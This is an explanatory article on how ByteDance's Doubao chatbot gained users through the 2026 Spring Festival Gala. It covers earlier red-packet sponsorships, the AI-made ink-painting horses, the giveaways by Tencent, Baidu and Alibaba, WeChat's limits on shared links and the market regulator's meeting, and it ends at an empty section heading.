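# How ByteDance's Doubao won the 2026 Spring Festival contest for chatbot users

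## Doubao, the Spring Festival Gala and red packets before 2026

In February 2026 the Chinese technology company ByteDance promoted its chatbot app Doubao through the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television show, and with a prize draw and gifts of cash. More than 100 million people opened the app on the night of the show, 16 February. Pan and Goh, using figures from the tracking firm AICPB, reported for Reuters that ByteDance had beaten Alibaba and Tencent in the holiday contest for chatbot users, and that Doubao's daily total was about four times its level in early February. The size of the win is in dispute. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that a second tracking firm, QuestMobile, counted more than 144 million daily users. The Chinese press had also credited Doubao with 100 million in December, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold rise to that number in February.

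### Doubao up to December 2025

ByteDance owns the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. It began testing Doubao internally in June 2023 and released it to the public that August, two months before the rival chatbot Kimi and nine months before Tencent's Yuanbao. Doubao answers questions in conversation and makes pictures and video. ByteDance sells the AI models behind the app, the Doubao large model family, to other businesses through its cloud-computing arm, Volcano Engine.

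Much of the app's growth came through Douyin, which had about 880 million monthly users in January 2025. According to Sacra's *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem*, ByteDance began testing ways to open the chatbot from inside Douyin in late 2024, including through direct messages and the sidebar next to a video. TechNode also attributed part of the growth to unpaid traffic from Douyin and from Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. It is unclear how many users came this way.

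The sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a chatbot from a much smaller Chinese company, caught ByteDance off guard, according to Reuters' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* (2026). By August 2025, though, DeepSeek was losing ground and Doubao had 157 million monthly users, 6.6% more than in July and the most of any AI app in mainland China, according to QuestMobile figures cited in Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*.

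Daily, weekly and monthly figures for the same app can differ a great deal. An app's daily active users are the different people who open it on a given day, and its weekly and monthly active users are those who open it at least once in that week or month. The firms that produce these figures count devices or accounts, so someone with two phones may count twice. For example, an app might have ten users in a month, of whom four open it every day, three open it only on Saturdays, and three open it once, on the first Monday. The app then has four daily users on an ordinary Tuesday, seven weekly users in an ordinary week, and ten monthly users.

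Suppose a giveaway on a Tuesday brings in 20 new users, raising the daily count from four to 24, a sixfold rise. If five of them still open the app the following Tuesday, the daily count is nine. Retention, the share of new users who stay after the promotion ends, is 25%. Daily use has more than doubled, but the sixfold figure applies only to the day of the giveaway.

KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025) reported that in December 2025 QuestMobile put Doubao at 155 million weekly users, nearly twice DeepSeek's total. Yuanbao, Ant Group's AQ and Alibaba's Qwen came next. The same month, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users. Together, the two numbers would mean that about two in three of the week's users opened the app on any given day, though the weekly number is an outside estimate and the daily one came from inside the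 company.

36Kr's report relies on unnamed people with knowledge of ByteDance's internal data. TechNode's item summarises that report, and KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* (2025) adapts it into English, so the three are one piece of evidence. That evidence still has some weight, because a company can count its daily users from its own server data, while a tracking firm has to estimate them.

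One of 36Kr's insiders added that ByteDance had spent less on marketing and user growth for Doubao than for any of its other products that had reached 100 million daily users. Free placement inside Douyin probably explains a good part of that, though it takes up screen space that ByteDance could otherwise sell or use. By contrast, Tencent had spent nearly 6 billion yuan (about $840 million) on advertising for Yuanbao by July 2025, according to AppGrowing data cited by KrASIA.

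The insiders also told 36Kr that user retention had stayed strong through 2025. Some were less sure about the app's finances, because every answer uses computing power and ByteDance had no clear plan to make money from the app. By December the Doubao large model was processing more than 50 trillion tokens (small units of text or other data) a day, including those it processed for business customers.

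So when ByteDance took on the 2026 gala, Doubao was already the market leader, with a cheap supply of new users from Douyin.

### The gala and its audience

The Spring Festival Gala is a live variety show of songs, dance, comedy and official messages that the state broadcaster has aired every Lunar New Year's Eve since 1983. It runs for about four and a half hours, ending after midnight, and many families have it on in the background while three generations make dumplings and talk.

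The Gala's audience is enormous, but estimates of its size depend on what is counted. *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (Chen, 2026) reported 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that an average of 325 million people were watching or listening at any minute, with a peak above 400 million. The average is the better guide for a sponsor whose prize round lasts only a few minutes. CGTN also reported 23 billion in "all-media viewership", which must be a count of views because it is many times China's population. All of these figures come from the broadcaster, which has a strong incentive to publish large ones.

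The gala's sponsors have changed with the Chinese economy. Makers of watches, bicycles and sewing machines paid for the show in the 1980s, and makers of household appliances and liquor did so in the 1990s, according to Campaign Asia's *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship* (2019). Since 2015, internet companies have held the most contested sponsorship, which they use to hand out digital red packets.

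A red packet is a holiday gift of cash, traditionally given to relatives and friends in a red paper envelope. For an app company, a red packet on the gala has an advantage over an ordinary commercial because viewers have to open the app to get the money. It also reaches people whom other advertising misses. Wu Daiqi, the head of a Shenzhen company, made this point in Tongji University's press digest *全国人均14元* (2021). Wu said the large platforms all wanted users they had not yet won in smaller cities and the countryside, and a red-packet game could quickly get these people to download an app and link a payment method to it.

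### WeChat's red packets in 2015

Every later sponsor has had in mind the precedent of red packets on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app (called Weixin in China). WeChat had added a payment service in 2013, a decade after Alibaba started Alipay. Alipay had about 300 million users, while WeChat's service had very few. In January 2014 Tencent introduced digital red packets. A user put in a sum of money, and WeChat divided it among the first friends in a group to tap. Over seven days of that year's holiday, more than 8 million people opened a WeChat payment account and linked a bank card, according to the Tongji digest.

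Tencent bought the role of interactive partner for the following year's gala. The digest puts the fee at 53 million yuan, and IMD's *The red envelope war* puts it slightly lower, at $7.7 million. The show drew about 690 million television viewers, so Tencent paid roughly 0.08 yuan per viewer. It didn't have to provide all the prize money itself. TechNode's *WeChat Payment Clear Winner in Tencent Alibaba Digital Lucky Money War* (2015) reported that companies such as JD.com, Huawei and Haier supplied cash and coupons worth 500 million yuan in return for having their names shown to the winners.

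*2015 央視春晚收視觀察* (王, 2015), a research note for Taiwan's public broadcaster, describes how viewers took part in the gala through WeChat. Early in the show, they could use the app's Shake feature to receive greetings from the performers by shaking their phones. The red packets began at around ten o'clock. The presenters reminded the audience to shake, and a large studio screen showed the running count. Tencent's servers clogged under the load. Many people got nothing or got advertisements, and one complained online of wearing out a hand without winning once. The rate passed 800 million shakes a minute at 10:34 p.m., and the total had reached 11 billion by 12:48 a.m.

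Tencent gave out 120 million packets through the shaking game, an average of about four yuan each if they accounted for the whole 500 million yuan. Accounts of that night often give a figure of more than 1 billion packets, which also includes those that users sent one another.

Red packets turned viewers into users of WeChat's payment service, whether or not they linked a bank card. The money went into a balance inside WeChat. Winners had to link a card to move the money to a bank account or to accept a packet above a certain size, and WeChat could then take payments from that card for anything else they bought through the app. Winners who did not link a card had a few yuan in WeChat, and it was easiest to spend the money there or send it to a friend.

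The number of cards that users linked because of the gala is less certain than accounts usually suggest. In *Games, Memes, and Giveaways*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chan and Segal (2020) credited Tencent's $8 million sponsorship with getting more than 200 million users to link their payment details. TechNode had reported the same number in February 2015, but as a rumour that WeChat would not confirm.

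Tencent's disclosures rule it out. Tencent said on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2014 that users had already linked more than 100 million WeChat and QQ accounts to bank accounts (QQ is its older messaging service). Tencent (2015) reported in its third-quarter 2015 results that the number had passed 200 million in September. The gain over those nine months or so was therefore around 100 million at most. Tencent did not publish the gala's share, which must be smaller still.

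Even so, Ma Huateng, Tencent's chief executive, credited the campaign's red packets with spurring adoption of the company's payment services when Tencent (2015) announced its first-quarter results. Tencent (2016) reported that monthly users of those services grew more than sevenfold over the year, and during six days of the 2016 holiday people exchanged over 32 billion red packets through WeChat. Lee and Carsten (2016) calculated in *WeChat payments rocket as China's Tencent rides gaming wave* that the service was by then on course to handle more than $500 billion of transactions a year. Tencent also attributed the growth to online shopping and transfers between friends, so the gala gave a strong push to a business that was also growing for other reasons.

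The promotion worked in large part because the prize was tied to the product. People had to use the payment service to collect the money, and any card they linked stayed linked after the holiday. An app that gives prizes for an unrelated action has no such tie, so it has to find another way to bring new users back.

The broadcaster also gained viewing time. The average viewer watched the 2015 show for 155.5 minutes, up from 66 the year before, although its television rating of 28.37% was the lowest in the eight years of published figures. 王 attributed some of the increase in viewing time to people waiting for red packets, and said the show itself had become a sideshow.

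### The sponsors after WeChat

Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, compared WeChat's red-packet campaign to the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Alibaba outbid Tencent for the next gala. Alipay paid 268.8 million yuan to sponsor the 2016 show, about five times WeChat's fee, and was the sponsor again in 2017. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao took over in 2018. The short-video app Kuaishou gave out the red packets in 2020, and Douyin gave them out in 2021.

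The search company Baidu sponsored the red packets at the 2019 gala, although KrASIA's version of the 36Kr report names Douyin as the gala's partner in both 2019 and 2021. *Baidu Will Become The Exclusive Hongbao Sponsor For Spring Festival Gala 2019* (Li, 2019) reports that Baidu and the state broadcaster jointly announced the exclusive sponsorship that January. Campaign Asia at the time listed Douyin only among the other technology companies advertising on the show.

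Baidu's campaign also resembles Doubao's more closely than WeChat's does, because Baidu's main aim was to get people to open its apps. It gave away 1.9 billion yuan over eight days, ending on the night of the gala, and spread the packets across its search, map, video and storage apps. Baidu reported that its daily users rose from 160 million to 300 million. The higher figure was counted at the height of the giveaway, so it doesn't show how many of the extra 140 million were still opening a Baidu app a month later.

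By the early 2020s the packets had lost some of their appeal. Seven platforms alone offered close to 11 billion yuan in cash, coupons and subsidies for the 2021 holiday, while ten platforms had offered about 6 billion the year before, by the Tongji digest's incomplete count. Individual winners received little of this money. In Alipay's yearly game of collecting five lucky cards, users who completed the set received an average of 271.66 yuan in 2016, but less than two yuan in each year from 2017 to 2020.

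## The gala partnership, December 2025 to February 2026

ByteDance's agreement with the state broadcaster for the 2026 gala covered red packets and also made Volcano Engine, the company's cloud-computing arm, the show's exclusive AI cloud partner. Doubao became the app through which viewers at home could take part.

Chinese media first reported a deal on 23 December 2025. Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner for the 2026 Spring Festival* (2025) dates Volcano Engine's official announcement to Monday, 29 December. Zhang and Xing's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner for China’s 2026 Spring Festival* (2025) reports that the news came out a day earlier, at an event in Beijing where the broadcaster named the gala's other venues. Most likely the broadcaster revealed the partnership on Sunday and the company confirmed it on Monday.

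Both accounts say the partnership covered making the programmes, running the online interaction and streaming live video. Zhang and Xing mention Doubao only as a family of models, and Pandaily relies on earlier media reports for its description of the app's part, a set of interactive features. The formal partner was a business that sells computing to other companies, even though the consumer app got most of the attention on the night.

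### Production, streaming and airtime

Through the partnership, ByteDance helped to make the show and to stream it, and the presenters repeatedly invited viewers to open Doubao.

The streaming was the least new of these. Volcano Engine had supported Douyin's own livestreams of the gala for five years, and in 2021 it handled 70.3 billion red-packet interactions on Douyin. Neither Pandaily nor Zhang and Xing give the share of the 2026 stream it carried. A live broadcast to hundreds of millions of people is a good way for a cloud company to advertise to business customers. Volcano Engine said that more than a million companies and developers already used the Doubao large model, and that its 2025 revenue was more than 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion).

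Running the interaction took much more computing power than in the red-packet years. To pay out a red packet, a server only has to choose a sum and record it, whereas generating a picture requires an AI model to do a great deal of arithmetic. Cheng, in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*, reported a Volcano Engine executive's estimates that a red-packet request takes less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a measure of computing power equal to a trillion operations per second) and an AI-generated visual takes roughly ten. Cheng describes the gap as millions of times, but the two estimates imply only that it is more than 100,000 times. Even so, few companies without a large cloud business could have offered the broadcaster this kind of event.

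The presenters' invitations to open the app and make New Year greetings or portraits of themselves probably mattered most for Doubao's user numbers. Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) judged that Doubao eclipsed Volcano Engine, the official partner, because it appeared on screen so often. The newsletter writer aiproem argued in *Part III* that ordinary viewers take a place in the show as a sign that they can trust a brand and its technology. If that opinion is right, it would help explain why companies compete for even a few seconds on screen.

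Many viewers had still never tried a chatbot. Zheng's *ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Target Lunar New Year TV Galas* cites official figures showing that 515 million people in China used generative AI in June 2025, double the number six months earlier but still an adoption rate of only 37%. The gala could reach much of the other 63%, including older relatives who would not have seen a promotion inside Douyin.

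The production work also advertised the app. After one segment, the presenters disclosed that Doubao's image and video tools had generated the visuals. They meant the model family, but the chatbot app has the same name.

### The price and the other bidders

Neither Pandaily nor Zhang and Xing give a price for the deal, and no reliable figure has emerged since. Other gala deals give only a rough idea of the scale. Alipay paid more than 250 million yuan a decade earlier. For the 2026 show, AsiaNews (2026) put the partnerships of four robot makers, Unitree, Magiclab, Galbot and Noetix, at 100 million yuan ($14 million), but did not make clear whether that was the price of each deal or the total.

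ByteDance had a broader role than a robot maker with a few minutes on stage, so its fee could plausibly have been in the hundreds of millions of yuan. That figure is a guess based on the comparisons, and it excludes in-kind contributions such as the engineers, models and computing power that ByteDance supplied, which the broadcaster might otherwise have had to buy.

Morgan Stanley estimated that the leading apps spent more than $1.1 billion on the holiday, Ruwitch reported. That figure combines several companies' promotions, so it doesn't show what any one of them paid for television.

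The bidding is just as obscure. Alibaba is the obvious candidate for a losing bidder, since its cloud arm had sponsored the gala in 2025. Chen (2026), in *China’s tech companies vie for attention on CCTV’s festival gala*, wrote that ByteDance's partnership had shut Alibaba out, and that Alibaba instead sponsored regional galas in Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan to promote Qwen. Alibaba may have bid to keep its place and lost, or it may have decided that the regional shows were better value. Chen does not say which. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, the *South China Morning Post*.)

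The exclusivity covered only AI cloud services on one broadcaster's show. The robot makers had their own partnerships with the gala, and Chen lists the video platforms Kuaishou and Bilibili and the social network RedNote among the other companies involved. Zheng reported in late January that Tencent and Baidu also planned to offer cash red packets through their AI apps during New Year television shows. ByteDance had the biggest show, but its rivals could still reach television viewers.

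Money may not have been the only consideration. When the online retailer JD.com became the gala's partner in 2022, during the government's crackdown on large technology companies, South China Morning Post's *JD.com wins Spring Festival Gala partnership, following ByteDance, Tencent, and Alibaba* described the role as a sign of political approval as well as financial power. Chen called the 2026 gala a signal of alignment with Beijing's industrial priorities. A state broadcaster that wanted to show off Chinese AI had a reason to favour a company that could also supply some of the gala's visuals, even if another company had offered more money.

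### Whether the prizes bought the placement

ByteDance unveiled its prizes on 10 February, six weeks after Volcano Engine announced the partnership. CNBC, the American business news channel, reportedly said that ByteDance gave out the prizes to secure prime placement in the gala. If so, the giveaway was part of what ByteDance paid for its airtime.

The show's history gives the idea some support, because in several earlier years the giveaway was what a sponsor bought. Ding (2020) reported in *Alibaba's Taobao to Host Online Raffle During Lunar New Year TV Gala* that Taobao had won the right to hold a raffle in which each winner could get up to 49,999 yuan ($7,250) of goods. JD.com's role in 2022 was to distribute cash. It returned in 2024 as the gala's "exclusive interactive partner", offering cash and up to 100 million gifts, according to Deng in *Chinese e-commerce giant JD.com bets big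 on Lunar New Year gala*.

Even in those deals, the prizes went to viewers, not the broadcaster. Tencent's fee in 2015, for example, was separate from the prize money. A giveaway increases viewing time, so the broadcaster might well require a sponsor to hold one, but that would still be different from charging for the slot.

Coverage of the 2026 prizes describes them as Doubao's own promotion. Caixin Global (2026) called them part of a marketing campaign for the app, and The Information called them a sweepstakes for its users. Chen also presents them as a promotion for Doubao and describes the cloud partnership separately. None of the three mentions a contract that required the prizes.

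ByteDance had another motive for choosing expensive gadgets. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance shows off its ChatGPT in the spring node* (2026), an unsigned report in translation, states that the products came from customers of the Doubao large model. An unnamed ByteDance employee told the publication the company wanted to show AI serving many industries. If so, the prizes also helped advertise Volcano Engine's business.

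The dates are the strongest evidence against CNBC's wording. By 10 February, Volcano Engine had been the gala's partner for six weeks, and its engineers had been working on the show for about four weeks. The prizes could have helped win the deal only if ByteDance had promised them privately in December. That is possible, since Pandaily reported that month that Doubao would provide interactive features, and viewers had come to expect prizes from a gala sponsor.

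The aiproem newsletter uses a similar phrase but attributes the airtime to the partnership, saying Doubao "secured a prime marketing position" as the gala's official AI partner. The sentence borrows from Caixin Global's article, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it fits the order of events better. ByteDance most likely got the airtime through the partnership, then used the prizes to persuade viewers to follow the presenters' instructions. Whether the contract also required ByteDance to hold a giveaway is unknown.

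### The ink-painting horses

The best-documented part of the production work is a sequence of galloping horses in the style of a Chinese ink painting, made for the start of the Year of the Horse. ByteDance produced it with Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video clips with sound from written instructions. The account comes from ByteDance's team, through a 36Kr article that Cheng adapted, and quotes none of the gala's directors.

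About a month before the show, the directors asked Volcano Engine to animate a painting of several distinct horses in the style of the modern painter Xu Beihong. The horses only needed to do a simple trot. ByteDance was then about 30% of the way through training Seedance 2.0, and its engineers could not promise a usable result.

Traditional Chinese ink painting is hard for a video model to reproduce. Video models learn how things look and move from a very large number of examples, and comparatively few examples of ink painting exist. The style also relies on loose, expressive brushstrokes, and a model trained mostly on realistic footage may add muscle and hair where the painter left a single stroke or blank paper. The directors supplied no storyboard or movement reference, so the engineers also had to decide how an ink-painted horse should run.

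They first made keyframes, which are still images that fix how a scene should look at chosen moments, and then built the motion around them instead of asking the model for the whole sequence at once. With a written prompt alone, the model might change a horse's colour or drop one of its legs halfway through a clip. Keyframes reduce the risk of such errors because each one shows the model again what every horse looks like.

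At the busiest stage, the team made dozens of versions a week, sometimes more than 100. ByteDance said it had not adapted a separate model for the gala and the engineers had worked with Seedance 2.0 as it stood at each stage of training. The directors' comments also went back into training. If both statements are right, the gala influenced the general model that ByteDance later released, though the account does not show how much.

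At first, the engineers proposed what to do in the sequence while the directors learned what was possible. Once the model had improved and the team estimated its usability at roughly 80–90%, the directors took over again and gave detailed artistic instructions. The account does not define usability, but the term probably means the share of clips good enough to work with.

The finished sequence lasts about a minute. The horses scatter, come together, appear in close-up and interact, then return to their places in the painting. Each keeps its colour and posture. ByteDance says Seedance 2.0 produces clips of 15 to 30 seconds, so a minute of film would have needed at least two.

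Resolution was also a problem. Seedance 2.0 could produce video at up to 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), at 24 frames a second. The gala needed 8K, which is normally 7,680 by 4,320 pixels and has 36 times as many pixels in each frame. ByteDance built a separate system to enlarge the footage and meet the broadcast's requirements for brightness and colour. That system had to add most of the fine detail on an 8K screen.

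Gala viewers could see the horses, and users of the released model could check its 720p limit. ByteDance's account is the only evidence for the date of the request, the 30% figure, the number of versions, the absence of a special model and the handover to the directors. None of these claims is implausible, but ByteDance was selling Seedance 2.0 at the time, and a story in which an unfinished model met the demands of national television was useful to it.

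The horse footage is also a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could expect. ByteDance claimed that more than 80% of the released model's clips were usable. Cheng reported separately that, if one attempt in two succeeds, production costs about 1.4 yuan ($0.20) a second, or 84 yuan a minute. A team of engineers spent about a month on the gala's minute of footage, and their labour would have cost far more than 84 yuan, though they may have made many of the versions because the directors changed what they wanted, not because earlier versions had failed.

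AI visuals appeared elsewhere in the show. In one scene the Tang dynasty poet Bai Juyi drifted over water as he recited, and in another the Ming dynasty painter Xu Wei splashed ink that turned into petals. The dancer Liu Haocun performed in front of five digital doubles whose shadows and perspective changed with the lights and cameras. Cheng inferred from this that a computer was drawing them live, though the article does not identify the system.

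ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February, four days before the gala. Feng Ji, the founder of the studio behind the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, reportedly called it a "Black Myth moment" for Chinese AI. On 14 February the company released the Doubao-Seed 2.0 models, an update to the Doubao large model. According to GMT8 Press, Seedance 2.0 brought ByteDance back into the public conversation, which Tencent's and Alibaba's giveaways had dominated since the start of the month.

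## The rivals' giveaways and the regulator's warning, late January to mid-February

Baidu was the first of ByteDance's rivals to begin its holiday giveaway, on 26 January. Tencent followed on 1 February and Alibaba on 6 February. All three wanted people to open their AI apps, but Baidu mostly rewarded people for using its chatbot, Tencent for bringing in their friends, and Alibaba for placing an order.

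Baidu announced a budget of 500 million yuan and Tencent 1 billion. Alibaba then promised 3 billion yuan (about $430 million), twice as much as the other two together, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year* (Jones, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of 4.5 billion yuan for the three companies' spending on cash incentives. That equals the sum of the three announcements, so it is probably not a separate estimate. Not all of it was cash, since Alibaba also gave out vouchers. A 25-yuan voucher can cost Alibaba less than 25 yuan if the customer buys a cheaper drink or the shop bears part of the discount.

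### Baidu's cards and Yuanbao's links

Baidu used its giveaway to promote Ernie Assistant (Wenxin in Chinese), the chatbot inside its main search app, according to Asia Society. One person could win up to 10,000 yuan, according to China Economic Review's *China's tech giants to hand out millions for Lunar New Year*. According to iTiger's *Red Packet Wars Ignite!*, users took part by trying the assistant's functions and collecting cards, though the article's English translation gives Baidu's and Tencent's budgets as ten times their real size. Because the assistant was inside the search app, Baidu could reach its existing users without asking them to install anything, but many who opened it for a card may already have been using Baidu every day.

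Yuanbao is a separate app, so Tencent had to persuade people to download it. Anyone with an up-to-date version could collect a basic red packet without completing a task. Users got another draw each time someone claimed a packet through their link, up to 30, according to 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026).

A rule like this can spread an app quickly. Suppose a user posts a link in a family group and ten relatives claim a packet through it. The user gets ten more draws, and each relative now has a link to post in other groups. If each brings in two more people, the original message has led to 30 claims. The sender loses nothing by posting in one more group, but everyone in that group has to put up with another advertisement.

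By the second day, the links had flooded work, neighbourhood, family and alumni groups on WeChat. The commentator Ma Jinnan (2026) wrote in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations* that many people had been removed from groups for posting them. Some users reportedly set up groups just for exchanging links. People in those groups could help one another earn draws, so some of the claims probably brought in no new users.

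Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, had told employees that he hoped the campaign would repeat the success of WeChat's red packets in 2015. Ma Jinnan thought the comparison was poor. WeChat's payment service was for sending and receiving money, while Yuanbao was for answering questions, and someone who had collected a few yuan had no particular reason to ask it anything. Tencent also tried to interest the new users in Yuanbao Party, a feature that let people chat in groups with the AI and watch or listen to things together, but their friends and relatives already had groups on WeChat. The article, published on 2 February, predicted that people would take the money and leave.

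Tencent's giveaway worked initially, taking Yuanbao to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in China for four days. The app briefly failed on 2 February, which Tencent blamed on a surge in traffic. Doubao, which had led the chart for months, was down to fifth on 4 February. The chart reflects new downloads, so Doubao's fall does not mean that fewer people were using it.

### Alibaba's free milk tea

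Alibaba announced its campaign on 2 February. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026) listed the businesses taking part, including Taobao Flash Sale (fast local delivery), Fliggy (travel), Damai (tickets) and the supermarket chain Hema. Alibaba had connected its chatbot to shops and services it already ran, and it used the giveaway to get people to try the combination.

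The main prize was a voucher worth 25 yuan, enough for a milk tea. Users got one for downloading or updating Qwen, and each time they invited a new user, both received another. Each person could get up to 21 vouchers, worth 525 yuan in all, according to Wallstreetcn's *DouBao's entry has made the Spring Festival AI competition even more intense*. Alibaba's whole budget would have covered only 120 million vouchers at full value.

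To spend a voucher on tea, a user could type or say "I want to order a milk tea". Qwen then suggested drinks from nearby shops, and the user chose one and said how it should be made. If the user had an Alipay account, Qwen could fill in the delivery address and take payment with one tap. The vouchers were meant to get people used to buying things through a chatbot, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), a version of Ruwitch's NPR article.

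More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted the vouchers, including Heytea and Luckin outlets, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Alibaba gave away over a million teas in less than three hours, and users in several parts of China could not load the campaign page. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article gives a total of more than 10 million orders within nine hours. Delivery drivers queued outside tea shops, some of which could not keep up.

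Alibaba also offered cash. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen Yangyuan, 2026) reported that anyone who brought in three friends in a day entered a draw for up to 10,000 yuan. A second stage, with cash red packets of up to 2,888 yuan, was due to start on 13 February.

Of the three campaigns, Alibaba's was the most like WeChat's in 2015, because customers used the new product to get their prize. But the vouchers gave customers less reason to stay than a linked bank card did, since anyone who had used them up could go back to ordering tea through an ordinary delivery app.

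### WeChat restricts the links

On the morning of 4 February, WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, announced that it had restricted links from Tencent's own Yuanbao campaign after users complained. It said the campaign used tasks and red packets to induce people to share links frequently in group chats, which disrupted the platform and harassed other users. WeChat had long banned such "induced sharing".

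From then on, tapping a Yuanbao link in WeChat produced a warning. Users could still copy the address into a browser, but the extra steps were likely to put many off. *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026) reports that the restriction arrived on the first day Yuanbao users could withdraw their winnings. WeChat and Yuanbao belong to different business groups within Tencent. About ten minutes after WeChat's announcement, Yuanbao's team said on the social network RedNote that it was urgently changing how sharing worked.

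Two days earlier, Tencent employees had apparently thought the design was acceptable. Huang quotes an internal letter, first reported by the Chinese news site The Paper, which gave the preliminary view that the campaign was "fundamentally different" from malicious marketing because anyone could take the basic red packet without completing a task. 刺猬公社 treated the letter as unconfirmed. The argument was sound for the basic packet, but it did not account for the extra draws, which gave users their reason to keep posting links.

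WeChat restricted Baidu's links next, on 5 February according to Wallstreetcn, although a news item listed on DoNews' *元宝* page is dated 4 February. It restricted Qwen's links on 6 February, the day Qwen's campaign opened. WeChat's public relations director said that "we treat everyone equally", and the sequence mostly supports this, since Tencent's own app, Yuanbao, was the first to lose its links. The timing still helped some companies more than others, as Yuanbao had three days of sharing before the restriction and Baidu had about ten, while Qwen had a few hours at most.

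All three companies turned to codes that users could copy. The user pastes a short piece of text into a chat instead of a link. A friend who wants the red packet copies the text and opens the app, which typically recognises the code and credits the sender. Because the code is plain text, WeChat has no web page to block. But the friend needs to have the app already or install it, whereas a link can immediately open a page offering the money.

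WeChat had imposed similar limits before the 2018 holiday, when it barred several platforms, including ByteDance's news app Toutiao and Tencent's own sports site, from using red packets to get people to post links on its social feed (Dou, 2018, *WeChat Bans Share-to-Moments by Other Platforms Over Spring Festival*). The companies that built their 2026 campaigns around sharing must have known the risk. Tencent may have hoped for an exception, or judged that a few days of free distribution were worth the risk.

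Doubao depended much less on WeChat. Wallstreetcn contrasted Doubao's use of the gala with the other apps' reliance on users to spread the word. Ma Jinnan argued that Tencent had chosen to compete on its own social network because trying to win the gala slot was not worth the cost, though the article gives no evidence of how Tencent made the decision. It is reasonable to infer that WeChat's restrictions hurt Doubao less, though neither writer says so. A presenter's invitation reaches viewers directly, and they can open or install the app without a link from a friend. ByteDance could also promote Doubao inside Douyin, where WeChat's rules do not apply.

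Those rules applied even to companies with a television deal. In 2019 WeChat blocked campaign links from Baidu, the gala's red-packet sponsor that year, Chan reported for Campaign Asia. Baidu still reported a surge in daily users, which suggests that a sponsor featured in the broadcast could do without WeChat links, although Baidu could also promote the giveaway in its own apps.

### The regulator's meeting of 13 February

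On 13 February, three days before the gala, China's State Administration for Market Regulation called in seven platforms: Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, the online retailer JD.com, the food-delivery company Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. Chinese regulators often use such meetings to warn companies without opening a formal case.

The regulator published its account the next day. It told the companies to take responsibility for their conduct and make their promotions comply with the law. It cited four laws, which cover unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce (Cheng, 2026, *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*). It also warned against "involutionary" competition, a common Chinese term for rivalry that erodes everyone's profits without much benefit to customers.

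The statement does not mention chatbots, AI or red packets, at least in the translation in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026). It does not name a campaign or accuse any company of breaking a particular rule. The law firm CMS says in its *China regulatory update* that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI promotions, but the update's heading presents them as the reason for the summons.

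Judging by the list of companies, the officials most likely had two contests in mind, one over chatbot users and one over food delivery. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance were the four companies competing for chatbot users, and the meeting took place at the height of that contest. JD.com and Meituan were better known for their part in a long subsidy war over food delivery, and Taobao Flash Sale was in the same market. The regulator had summoned JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's delivery service Ele.me in May 2025 and again in July, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). Qwen's free tea was part of both contests, since Alibaba was using delivery subsidies to promote a chatbot.

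That Friday the regulator also issued guidelines to help platforms comply with antitrust law. They list eight high-risk practices, including selling below cost and forcing business partners into exclusive deals, according to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026). The guidelines probably weren't a response to the Qwen and Yuanbao promotions, although a free drink is an obvious example of selling below cost. They cover online platforms in general, and officials would have needed far longer than the two weeks of promotions to prepare them.

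Alibaba expanded its giveaway after the meeting. On 14 February it extended Qwen's free orders by three days, to Lunar New Year's Day, and let each person claim ten more 25-yuan vouchers. The new vouchers also covered more services, as Alibaba began to promote cinema tickets, admission to attractions and hotel bookings through the chatbot, according to Sina's *从AI点单到AI买门票、订酒店,千问大免单活动接入飞猪* (2026). ByteDance also went ahead with its prizes at the gala.

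Regulators do not seem to have penalised any company over the AI giveaways. The 3.6 billion yuan in fines on seven e-commerce platforms in April, included in CMS's survey of enforcement in 2026, were for food-safety failures. On 11 June, Beijing's city regulator summoned five shopping platforms, including Douyin, over promotions for the midyear "6·18" sales (刘, 2026, *北京市市场监督管理局约谈5家电商平台*). Officials objected that some platforms had not disclosed how much they were actually spending on subsidies or how they split the cost with merchants. They also criticised a RedNote prize draw that advertised the number of prizes but not the odds of winning. They did not mention the chatbot campaigns in their published complaints.

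## Doubao's prize draws, 10 to 16 February

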